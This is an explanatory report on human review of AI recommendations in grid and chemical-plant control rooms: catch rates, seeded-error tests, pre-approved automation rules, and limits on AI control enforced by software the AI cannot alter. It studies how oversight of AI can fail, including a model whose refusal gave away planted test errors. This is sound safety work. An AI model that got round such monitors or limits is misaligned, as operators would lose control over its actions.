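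Operators can also act too quickly for their tools to keep up. EPRI found that in one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Contingency analysis tools usually run every five to 15 minutes, so a five-minute-old result could have described the grid as it was 12 actions earlier. AI recommendations based on that result would also have been out of date, and a final check before dispatch should have cancelled most of them.

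### Automating the reactors

The panel's remedy for slow manual switching is to automate it. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the recommendation as automatic control of shunt reactors by the grid companies. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes it more cautiously, as a call to analyse possible approaches and consider a common European one where appropriate.

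EPRI reports that the French grid company RTE already automates about half of its reactors and similar equipment. In Sweden, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession, faster than an operator could have approved each action. The switching helped to prevent a collapse.

Automatic reactors would probably have been most useful in Spain during the minute before the first trip. Once plants began disconnecting, the grid needed devices that respond in a fraction of a second. Spain's energy ministry, MITECO, plans to add both, including 20 new reactors, another eight with magnetically adjustable absorption, and four electronic compensators (STATCOMs).

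### Approval in advance

When an action is too fast for a person to approve, people can still approve the rule that triggers it, as they do for remedial action schemes. Engineers write and test the rule, and someone with authority approves it for use. For example, a grid company might approve this invented rule for the reactors at one substation:

```
while the rule is switched on:
    voltage above 415 kV for 2 seconds:   connect one reactor
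    voltage below 385 kV for 2 seconds:   disconnect one reactor
    after any switching:                  wait 10 seconds
    after 4 switchings in 10 minutes:     stop and alert the operator
```

The wide gap between the two voltages stops the rule from repeatedly connecting and disconnecting the same reactor. The ten-second wait gives the voltage time to settle. The limit of four prevents a faulty sensor from switching every reactor, though it would also stop the rule in a real emergency that needed five.

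Testing can find mistakes in such a rule before they affect the grid. When the voltage oscillates at 0.63 cycles a second, it stays above its average for about 0.8 seconds at a time, so the rule does not respond as long as the average is below 415 kV. At 0.2 cycles a second, it stays above its average for 2.5 seconds. If that average is just under 415 kV, the rule will connect a reactor at the top of a swing, when the grid may not need one. Engineers who tested only the faster oscillation would miss this. They could fix it by requiring three seconds instead of two, but the rule would then respond more slowly to a genuine rise.

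Approving such a rule in advance gives several people weeks to review it, simulate it under thousands of conditions and ask the plant owners about their relay settings, which is not possible in a hurried control-room decision. The rule also works the same way at any hour. Operators keep some control because they can switch it off when they know a sensor is faulty or a crew is at work.

Albustami and colleagues' method prepares a response to each possible event by calculating beforehand how much reactive power each device should absorb. In one simulation, the loss of a large customer raised the voltage at a plant whose relay would disconnect it after 0.16 seconds. Without a response, that plant and nine others disconnected. With the prepared response, the voltage fell far enough to reset the relay after 0.13 seconds, and all the plants stayed connected. Across 108 events on four simulated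 grids, 1,363 plant trips occurred without a response and none occurred with the prepared one, within the two seconds the researchers examined.

Those results depend on accurate settings and apply to relays that reset as soon as the voltage falls below the level that triggered them. Real relays may reset only at a slightly lower level, and Albustami and colleagues found that a 2% difference can change the required response as much as the relay's delay does. If a relay acts faster than the quickest control, no response after the event can save the plant, so operators have to lower the risk beforehand, for instance by changing a transformer's setting or asking the owner to lengthen the delay.

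The company gives up a person's judgement about whether the rule makes sense in the particular case. The Iberian blackout is a warning about this as well as an argument for automation, because several arrangements that people had settled in advance contributed to it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the predefined measures against oscillations worsened the high voltage. Some plants' relays disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without any delay. The direct-current link to France kept exporting 1,000 MW, as instructed, while Spain was running out of power. Automatic disconnection of customers was designed for low frequency, and nobody had adapted it for high voltage.

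An advance approval can become outdated, just as the approval of a single action can. An action's approval lasts minutes, but a rule may stay in service for decades while the power plants around it change. The company should record the assumptions behind each rule, such as how many conventional plants are running, and have software switch the rule off or warn the operator when those assumptions no longer hold. It also needs to repeat the tests after major changes to the grid.

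In Spain, renewable plants must now demonstrate that they can follow a voltage target in real time before the grid company authorises them to provide voltage control (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The company gives this approval once, in advance, and the plant then makes its own adjustments continuously.

In this arrangement, AI can help engineers design a rule, which they then have weeks to check. It can also choose actions by itself within limits that people have approved, which is active control.

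With active control, the evidence has to cover the worst thing the AI could do within its limits. Suppose a company lets an AI system change the reactive power of ten plants by up to 50 MVAr each. If the AI reduced absorption by the full amount at all ten at once, the grid would lose 500 MVAr of absorption, about three times what it lost in the trip near Granada. An engineer who studied one plant at a time might miss this and approve the limit. The company would also need to limit the total change across the plants and enforce that limit in separate software that the AI cannot alter.

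## How many errors a human check removes

An operator who reviews AI recommendations will sometimes approve wrong ones and reject correct ones. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that reviewers can add errors. A company has to count both kinds of mistake to know how much its approval step helps.

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator rejects. As shares of all recommendations:

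wrong actions that pass = p(1 − h)

good recommendations rejected = (1 − p)f

Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, with p = 2%, h = 90% and f = 5%.

| | Operator rejects | Operator approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The review cuts the error rate from 2% of recommendations to about 0.2% of approved actions. But only 18 of the 67 refusals, or about 27%, are right. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a competent operator with a low false rejection rate can make more mistaken refusals than justified ones. If the tool improved until only two recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, and the operator's rates stayed the same, fewer than 4% of refusals would be right. A manager who looked only at the refusals might then tell a careful operator to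 stop refusing recommendations.

### When the check does net harm

Whether 49 mistaken refusals are a fair price for 18 caught errors depends on what each costs. Let C be the cost of carrying out a wrong action, L the loss from rejecting a good one, and k the cost of each review, including the delay. The average saving per recommendation is

phC − (1 − p)fL − k

The earlier figures were $100,000 for a wrong switching action and $50 for a five-minute review. This example also assumes $30 in congestion costs during each review, which makes k $80, and a cost of $2,000 for replacing a good switching action with a slower remedy. Over 1,000 recommendations, the review prevents $1.8 million of damage. It costs $98,000 in rejected good advice and $80,000 in time and delay, so it saves about $1.6 million overall.

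With the same costs and the same operator, the review breaks even when two recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. If only one is wrong, the review prevents $90,000 of damage and costs about $180,000. The result depends heavily on C, the average cost of a wrong action, which is hard to estimate if a wrong action has a small chance of causing a blackout. If C were $1 million, the review would break even at about one error in 5,000.

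The formula assumes that the operator still has time for another remedy after refusing a proposal. Suppose an overloaded line must be relieved within two minutes, and the other remedy, rescheduling a power plant, takes six. Refusing any proposal, good or bad, then leaves the line overloaded. Review would raise the number of bad outcomes per 1,000 such proposals from 20 to 69. These are the two errors that pass review and all 67 proposals that the operator refuses.

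### Telling wrong from right

One operator can catch more errors than another by being better at spotting them or by being more suspicious in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

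In the theory, every recommendation looks suspicious to the operator to some degree. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The operator rejects anything above a certain level of suspicion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average levels of suspicion. Response bias, written c, describes where the operator sets the level for rejection.

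Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the standard formulas to score people who check an AI's work. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. For the example:

d′ = z(h) − z(f) = 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.9

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)] = −½(1.28 − 1.64) ≈ 0.18

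A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. A c of zero means the operator misses errors at the same rate as they reject good advice. The example's c of 0.18 means the operator leans slightly towards approving, and a negative c would mean they lean towards rejecting. The three operators below have the same d′ of 2.9 and differ only in c.

| Operator | c | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong actions that pass, of 20 | Good advice rejected, of 980 |
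|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readier to approve | 0.86 | 73% | 1% | 5.5 | 10 |
| As in the example | 0.18 | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 |
| Readier to reject | −0.62 | 98% | 20% | 0.4 | 196 |

The distinction between d′ and c matters when a company wants to improve a poor catch rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that review other models' recommendations, points out that better discrimination and greater suspicion have opposite implications for design. Showing the age of each breaker reading could raise an operator's d′. Dropping the requirement to write a report after every rejection would probably change only c, so the operator would catch more errors but also refuse more good advice.

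Peh and colleagues also give a formula for the best place to draw the line. In the terms used here, it becomes

best c = ln[(1 − p)L / (pC)] / d′

With the costs above and 2% of recommendations wrong, the best c is very close to zero, so the operator in the example should be slightly more willing to reject recommendations. If only 0.2% are wrong, the best c rises to 0.79. The operator would then catch only 75% of errors but would reject only 1.2% of correct recommendations. The review, which had only broken even, would save about $46,000 per 1,000 recommendations.

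Some decline in the catch rate is therefore a sensible response to a better tool, but that doesn't excuse a company that has promised its regulator 90%. To stay at 90% without refusing more correct recommendations, the company has to raise d′ (how well operators tell wrong recommendations from right ones) by giving them better evidence or more skill.

### What approval rates leave open

Companies can read approval and override rates from their logs, but these rates alone don't show whether operators review recommendations carefully. The override rate is ph + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong recommendations that operators refuse, and f is the share of correct ones they refuse. Different values of p, h and f can give the same rate. Suppose operators refuse 20 of 1,000 recommendations. If 20 of the 1,000 were wrong, the operators may have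 caught all 20 errors, or they may have refused 20 recommendations at random, which would catch 0.4 errors on average. If none were wrong, all 20 refusals were mistakes.

The approval rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it is just as ambiguous. Accuracy is misleading here, because the operator in the example decides correctly 949 times in 1,000, while somebody who approved everything unread would be correct 980 times. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on AI assistance often measures accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so misses shifts in how much evidence people demand.

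Investigating the refusals would show how many were right, but not how many errors the operator approved. A random sample of 100 approvals would probably contain neither of the two errors in the example.

### Borrowing figures from alarm response

A company without its own measurements may use published figures for human reliability. The best-known figures for process plants come from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). When a safety function depends on an operator, HSE typically assumes that the operator of a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. If the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors the results, it may be able to reduce the failure rate to one in 100, but no lower.

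HSE's figures, like those in the process-industry handbook, are for operators who respond to alarms. Treating them as catch rates of 90% and 99% for the review of AI advice is therefore an assumption, although the example's 90% matches the typical figure. A wrong AI recommendation arrives without an alarm and looks like a solution. The figures also cover only failures to act, so they provide no false rejection rate. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which sets out what inspectors expect of such alarms, explicitly leaves open what reliability to assign to the operator.

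Some process-safety engineers are less optimistic than HSE even about alarms. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) put the lowest failure rate for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at one in ten "or a little better", and only where working conditions are excellent. Their method gives a company no credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault. A new kind of error in an AI tool's advice would fall into that category.

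A 90% catch rate is reasonable for a worked example, but it needs testing before it goes into a safety case. A claim of 99% needs much stronger support. For alarms, if the claimed failure rate is below one in ten, HSE treats the alarm and its operator as a safety-related system, which must meet a formal integrity standard.

### When the operator and the AI share faulty data

The calculation so far applies one catch rate to every error, which is misleading if some errors come from data that the operator also relies on. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations are the AI's own mistakes, and the operator catches 90% of them. The other five come from an outdated breaker position that also appears on the operator's screens. These five look exactly like correct recommendations, so the operator rejects them at the same 5% rate.

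| Source of the error | Wrong recommendations | Catch rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own mistakes | 15 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Data shared with the operator | 5 | 5% | 4.75 |
| All errors | 20 | 69% | 6.25 |

Three times as many errors now pass as in the first calculation, although the operator is just as careful. Training would help little, since an operator who caught all 15 of the AI's own mistakes would still let 4.75 errors through. A second operator who watched the same screens and could refuse anything the first had approved would also help little. If the second operator had the same rates and decided independently, the number of errors that pass would fall only from 6.25 to about 4.7, while mistaken refusals would almost double, from 49 to 96. Telephoning the substation would help more than either measure if it exposed three of the five shared errors, since only about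 3.5 errors would then pass.

The physics check mostly removes mistakes that only the AI makes, so errors the AI and the operator share make up a larger portion of those that remain. A catch rate measured on unfiltered recommendations will therefore overstate the portion of errors the operator catches after the check.

Process-safety engineers have a rule against giving such a check full credit. Bridges and colleagues count an operator as an independent layer of protection only if no single failure can disable both that layer and another. By the same rule, an operator who caused a problem doesn't count as protection against it. For example, a grid operator who entered the wrong breaker position would be a weak check on advice that relied on that entry.

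Nuclear engineers also allow for misleading displays when they estimate human error. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published guidance on one such method that puts faulty instruments in the worst category for displays. Bridges and colleagues, who adapted the method for process plants, multiply the error rate by 20 in that category. As a rough illustration, this would turn HSE's best figure of one failure in 100 into one in five.

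### Designing a seeded-error test

A company can measure its own catch rate by running a seeded-error test with both wrong and sound recommendations and counting how many of each the operators reject. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites similar tests in two other industries. In airport security, software projects fictitious weapons onto live X-ray images of luggage. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results are known to the examiners but not to the laboratory.

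The company first has to decide which errors operators should catch. For a switching tool, these might include an outdated breaker position, a wrong line rating and a missing step in a switching sequence. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, stress that a test measures detection only for the kinds of error it contains. They also require testers to score false alarms, because an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

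The size of the errors matters too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, but rarely changed their own ratings after noticing a problem. A grid company should therefore count an error as caught only if the operator rejects or corrects the recommendation, not if the operator merely expresses doubt.

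Even a mature programme can have difficulty making its test images realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport. Screeners there detected 88% of the projected threats. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. A gun might pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Screeners can learn to look for such flaws, and their scores then partly measure how well they recognise test images.

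Reviewers can also recognize a planted error from the AI recommendation itself. Peh and colleagues found that a language model refused to state a falsehood when instructed, and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. They now use separate software to insert errors after the model has replied. A grid company would also have to make the explanation, the simulation result and every relevant screen agree with the planted error, except where a real error would leave a clue. Reusing the tool's past errors avoids much of this work.

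A full simulator is the safest place for the test because nothing in it can reach real equipment. But operators know they are in a simulator, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the test will probably overstate how many errors operators catch. Testing during a normal shift is more realistic but also more dangerous, so the software must block every seeded command, whatever the operator answers, and reveal the test as soon as the operator has decided. The company should never plant false readings in the live SCADA system, because an operator might act on them in a way the test doesn't block. It should also suspend testing whenever the grid is in trouble.

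### How many errors to seed

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. If an operator's true catch rate is h, the chance of catching n errors out of n is hⁿ. A company that wants 95% confidence that the catch rate is above some target has to choose n large enough that an operator exactly at the target would get a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

targetⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(target)

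Catching 29 of 29 errors in a test supports a catch rate above 90% at 95% confidence, because an operator with a 90% catch rate would catch all 29 only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Supporting a rate above 99% takes 299 of 299, and catching five of five supports only about 55%. If the operator misses one error, the test needs more errors to support the same rate.

| Catch rate to support, at 95% confidence | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
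|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to set the test's length and the permitted number of misses in advance. If it repeats a 29-error test until somebody gets a perfect score, the 95% confidence level no longer applies. Good operators would also often fail this test. One who catches 95% of errors would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. A longer test that allows one or two misses is fairer.

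As in the tests of the approval software, the cases have to differ from one another, and the errors should be representative of real ones. If 29 operators each catch one error, the result supports a claim about the group's average, not about any one operator.

Bridges and colleagues report drills at three chemical companies in which supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. Operators passed all 98 drills, but no alarm had more than 12, and passing 12 out of 12 is only enough to support a success rate of at least 78%. Pooling all 98 drills supports a rate of at least 97%, provided that the alarms and operators are alike. Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which would lower the 97% to 94%. That is enough to support HSE's failure rate of one in ten, but not its one in 100.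 The cards also told operators about the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice a problem, which is the main task in reviewing AI advice.

A test also needs enough sound recommendations. Gan and Gan calculate that testing reviewers on 100 wrong and 100 sound cases would give d′ a standard error of about 0.25 if they catch half of the errors and reject 5% of the sound cases. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16. A perfect score gives no usable d′ because z(100%) is infinite, so Peh and colleagues add half a case to each count, which turns 29 of 29 into 29.5 of 30.

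The greatest practical difficulty is that errors are rare in real work. If the test uses the real error rate of 2%, an operator has to review 1,450 recommendations to encounter 29 errors, which takes about 121 hours at five minutes each. Encountering 299 errors would take nearly 1,250 hours. Making a fifth of the recommendations wrong cuts the shorter test to 12 hours, but operators who keep finding errors become more inclined to reject recommendations. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe the reverse effect in airport screeners, who detect fewer threats when threats are rare because they become less ready to respond.

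Signal detection theory offers a partial correction. Suppose operators catch 98% of the errors in the shorter test and reject 20% of the sound recommendations, which gives a d′ of 2.9. If an audit of their ordinary refusals shows that they reject only 1% of sound recommendations at work, the same d′ would give a catch rate at work of about 73%. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that operators check the thousandth routine recommendation as closely as they checked those in the test.

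## Evidence from grid and process-plant control rooms

The main studies of AI advice in control rooms don't give a company a realistic catch rate, because researchers did not plant known errors in the advice and count how many of those errors people caught. They watched people work with AI advice on simulated grids, in TenneT's control room and in a simulated chemical plant, and measured speed, workload, trust and how well people handled each problem. The studies are more useful for showing how people treat advice they distrust, and what they stop looking at once they have advice to follow.

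### A contingency-analysis tool at PNNL

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested a tool called ACAT in a replica of a grid control room. ACAT recommends what to do when contingency analysis shows that losing a line or transformer would violate a limit. Its developers trained a neural network on many simulated states of one grid with a fixed layout. An algorithm compares the grid's present state with known stable states and works out steps to reach one of them. The neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new violations. The operator reads the steps on a large screen and can ignore them.

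*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes a pilot with a single participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that he had a doctorate in power systems and had worked for several power companies. After training on a standard test grid with 118 connection points, he solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT. He could test remedies on a study console before carrying them out on a second console, which stood in for the real SCADA system.

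The researchers timed him and calculated two penalties. The system penalty adds up how far the equipment is outside its limits after he finishes. The action penalty measures how much he changed. Changes are penalized because rescheduling power plants costs money and switching a breaker carries some risk of failure.

| Scenario | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
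|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloaded lines (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Lost transformer, overload (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Lost line, risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Lost transformer, voltage collapse (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Risk of total blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

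The figures without ACAT are from his first attempt at each scenario. The zero is for a problem he had already solved twice and answered from memory.

ACAT made no statistically significant difference to his times, which is unsurprising with one person and seven scenarios. He was slower with it in four scenarios. In three of those, he met the problem with ACAT first, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the extra time. It can't explain the fourth, the overload after the lost transformer, because he had already solved that problem without ACAT and still took nearly twice as long with it. He spent some of the time on extra checks of the recommendation, and his action penalty was half what it had been without ACAT. The checks may well have been worthwhile, but he took 918 seconds, which is more than the 15 minutes available in the overloaded-line example.

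ACAT's advice was often poor. It too often recommended disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants. In every scenario, the participant found a remedy that didn't disconnect anyone, although his final settings left some limits violated in a few trials. This is the PNNL pilot's closest evidence of a person catching an AI tool's mistakes.

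This evidence does not give a catch rate, because nobody had decided beforehand which recommendations were wrong. The operator also had reasons to ignore the tool that were unrelated to the quality of its advice, so ignoring a wrong recommendation would not show that he had spotted the error. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know them by substation name, and he reported that interpreting a recommendation took longer than solving the problem himself. He avoided using the tool in many scenarios.

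The operator's ratings suggest that he tended to distrust ACAT. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in it was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. His trust stayed low for the overloaded lines and the first lost transformer, where he made smaller changes to the grid with ACAT than without it. He told the researchers that he hadn't seen enough of the tool to judge its reliability. His heart rate suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with ACAT. Wenskovitch and colleagues think this may have come from distrust, because he was examining advice he did not believe.

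### When the reviewer adds the error

One of the pilot's trials shows a reviewer making things worse. In the voltage-collapse scenario with the lost transformer, the participant used the study console with ACAT available and found a solution that removed every violation. On the SCADA console, he then skipped one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. The final system penalty was 79, compared with 46 without ACAT.

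The simulation was correct, and the man who ran it understood the result, but he carried out a shortened version of the plan he had simulated. Approval software that treated the shortened plan as a new action would have required another simulation before sending the plan, and that simulation would have shown the remaining violations.

In the hardest scenario, the operator lost his main means of checking because the contingency analysis could not reach a solution. The grid was possibly one more failure away from a blackout. He had the operations manual and, in one of the two trials, ACAT's recommendation, and he coped both times. But a physics check that screens proposals before the operator sees them depends on the same kind of calculation, which may fail when the grid is closest to collapse. Designers who use such a check must decide in advance how to handle a proposal that the solver can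 neither pass nor reject, and it would be a bad mistake to let it through as "no violations found".

PNNL followed the pilot with experiments on operations engineering staff. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson et al., 2023) compared people working with the AI recommender, people working without it and the recommender alone. In 83% of scenarios, a person with the recommender had a lower penalty for continuous control actions, such as changing a power plant's output, than the recommender alone. A person with the recommender did at least as well as a person without it in 57% of scenarios.

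People improved on the AI's plans in 83% of scenarios, but the AI tool helped people in only 57%. In the other 43%, they made larger adjustments with the tool than without it. Even the 83% is weak evidence that people catch errors, because the penalty used to compare plans measures the size of the adjustments. A small but wrong switching action would score better than a large but necessary change to a power plant's output.

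### TenneT's operators and GridOptions

The Dutch study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), has better participants. It tested GridOptions individually with all eight of the senior operators who use it, in TenneT's control room. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks with a known correct path, and all eight finished. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and two needed help more often.

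Three of the eight operators then carried out broader tasks while the researchers recorded every step. Two of the three had done especially well in the first part. They rated the workload at 0 out of 100 and the tool's usability at about 92. All eight operators answered the questionnaire on trust in AI, and their average score was 69.

GridOptions offers the operator several strategies, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Viebahn and colleagues expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is plausible, since operators must at least look at each strategy to compare them. But every strategy comes from the same model of the grid, so comparing them won't reveal a mistake in the model.

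The study could not test this because, according to Viebahn and colleagues, the AI did not offer a less ideal solution in any test situation. They propose studying such situations in further work and note that results might differ during a stressful shift.

The recordings suggest one point where an error could go unnoticed. The researchers expected operators to follow 20 steps, from opening the tool to viewing the exact switching actions on a drawing of the substation. The operators followed them almost perfectly, but sometimes skipped the last two and didn't open the drawing because they already knew which switching actions the strategy involved. This saves experienced operators time and normally does no harm. In the overloaded-line example, though, an operator who had just spoken to the maintenance crew might notice from the drawing that the tool has the breaker closed.

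The study's score for matching the expected sequence was 100%, which is a good result for an interface when its advice is sound. But an operator who stopped halfway to telephone a substation would have lowered the score, even though that operator might have been the only one to find a fault.

Eight operators would be enough for a modest seeded-error test. If each reviewed 30 proposals, six of them wrong, the group would face 48 errors. Catching at least 47 would support an average catch rate above 90% at 95% confidence, if the errors differed enough from one another. At five minutes per proposal, each operator would spend two and a half hours on the test.

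TenneT's later work focuses on the design of the tool. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes two control-room sessions in which senior and regional operators thought aloud. Operators have time to study a proposal a day ahead, when forecasts are uncertain, but little time close to real time, when the situation is clear. An operator reviewing tomorrow's switching may therefore be unable to tell a wrong proposal from a sensible one that a change in the weather will make unsuitable. By the time the difference is visible, there may be no time for a proper review.

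Koster and colleagues propose screens that let operators guide the AI's search as well as respond to its recommendations. For instance, an operator could fix the layout of one substation and ask for new strategies that keep it. In their design for a sudden outage, the operator limits the search to one region and the calculation to under five minutes. Restricting the search lets operators apply local knowledge that the AI lacks.

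### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

AI4REALNET, which lists the TenneT study among its publications, is running a larger evaluation. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes 12 scenarios across electricity, railways and air traffic, with software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures.

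These are nearly all the parts needed for a seeded-error test. A simulated attack that falsified a breaker reading could lead the AI to recommend the wrong switching action, and the researchers could record whether the operator refused it. According to the project's published description, however, the simulated attacks test the robustness of the AI, while the tests of people cover workload, trust and user experience. A seeded-error test would have to combine the two and count how many wrong recommendations operators approved.

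In slides from February 2026, Bessa gave April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the software at RTE. The project runs until March 2027. The project's results on CORDIS include the protocol and the TenneT study, but no operator results from the validation campaigns.

### The simulated formaldehyde plant

The process-plant experiments had more participants and a comparison group. For *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a control room around a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulation had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Of the 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, 23 used on-screen procedures and 25 had the same procedures plus an AI's suggestions.

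The AI combined two methods. A probabilistic model based on the plant's physics detected faults and compared the likely results of each possible action up to ten minutes ahead. It gave a range for each setting, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent then chose an exact value, such as 5.6. If the agent's value fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

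Each participant faced three faults. In the first, automatic control of the pressure in a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault came with a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor, and nobody could fix it from the control room. Reaction time is the time to the first control action, and response time is the time to the key action.

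| Fault | Reaction time without AI | With AI | Response time without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Cooling, with many alarms | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The group with AI had significantly shorter reaction times for the first two faults and significantly shorter response times for the second. For the third, the most like a real emergency, neither difference was statistically significant. People's times varied widely on that fault, and each group had only 21 usable records, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

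The faster reactions didn't clearly make the plant safer. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a further analysis of the same experiment, scored each run by whether it ended in a safe state, with air in the tank, with a plant shutdown or with an overheated reactor. The two groups' scores were nearly the same. A company that saw only the reaction times would expect a larger safety benefit from the tool.

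### Workload and awareness of the plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their evidence is thin. The overall workload index did not differ between the groups, and neither did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Participants with AI reported less frustration, and their heart rates were somewhat lower, with borderline statistical significance. The researchers ran seven comparisons on the workload questionnaire alone. If the AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 30%.

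Their finding about awareness is more worrying for anyone who relies on operators to approve AI recommendations. The groups did not differ in how they rated their own understanding after each scenario. But when the researchers asked them during the scenarios about the state of the plant and what would happen next, the group with AI scored significantly lower, mainly on monitoring and intervention.

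Together, the two results suggest that people using AI knew less about the plant without noticing it. This matters because operators can ask for more time if they know that something is unclear, but will probably just approve the AI's recommendation if they feel well informed.

Abbas and colleagues tracked where 17 of the participants looked. During the critical alarm, those with AI concentrated on its suggestions and the controls they were supposed to change, and looked less at the written procedure. The AI group also opened fewer of the detailed diagrams of the plant's sections. This is efficient when the advice is right, but operators may miss evidence that it is wrong if that evidence is on a diagram they haven't opened.

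However, among the participants with AI, those who followed its values more closely scored higher on the questions about the plant. Following good advice may have helped them understand what was going on, or the more capable students may have both understood the plant and recognised good advice. A correlation can't separate these explanations, and neither predicts what the same students would have done with bad advice.

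### Why the plant experiments could not detect a good refusal

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's value as ideal and counted any departure from it as the participant's error. This was defensible for their three faults, because they had designed the scenarios and knew the advice would restore the plant. But this scoring would penalize a participant who correctly rejected a bad value. A second measure compared each action with the written operating procedure. That measure would be the better starting point for a test with seeded errors, because the procedure stays the same when the AI is wrong.

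The advice was not perfect even in this experiment. In the nitrogen scenario, the model first attributed the problem to a control valve, then changed its diagnosis when the problem persisted after ten seconds. In the cooling scenario, it first recommended switching to manual control and changing a setting. When this did not solve the problem, it recommended calling the supervisor. The researchers did not report whether any participant doubted the first answer before seeing the second, though a log of screens opened and buttons pressed might still show this.

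A grid operator can't always rely on such a correction, because a wrong switching action can overload another line at once. A wrong nitrogen setting changes the tank's pressure gradually, which gives the operator time to see that it isn't working.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using AI support mainly when operators don't have time to work through the normal procedures, and encouraging them to use the procedures otherwise. This would preserve operators' knowledge of the plant, but they would rely on the AI most when they have the least chance to catch its mistakes. The recommendation makes sense if the company has separate evidence that the AI is reliable in those situations, but much less sense if its main evidence is that an operator approves everything.

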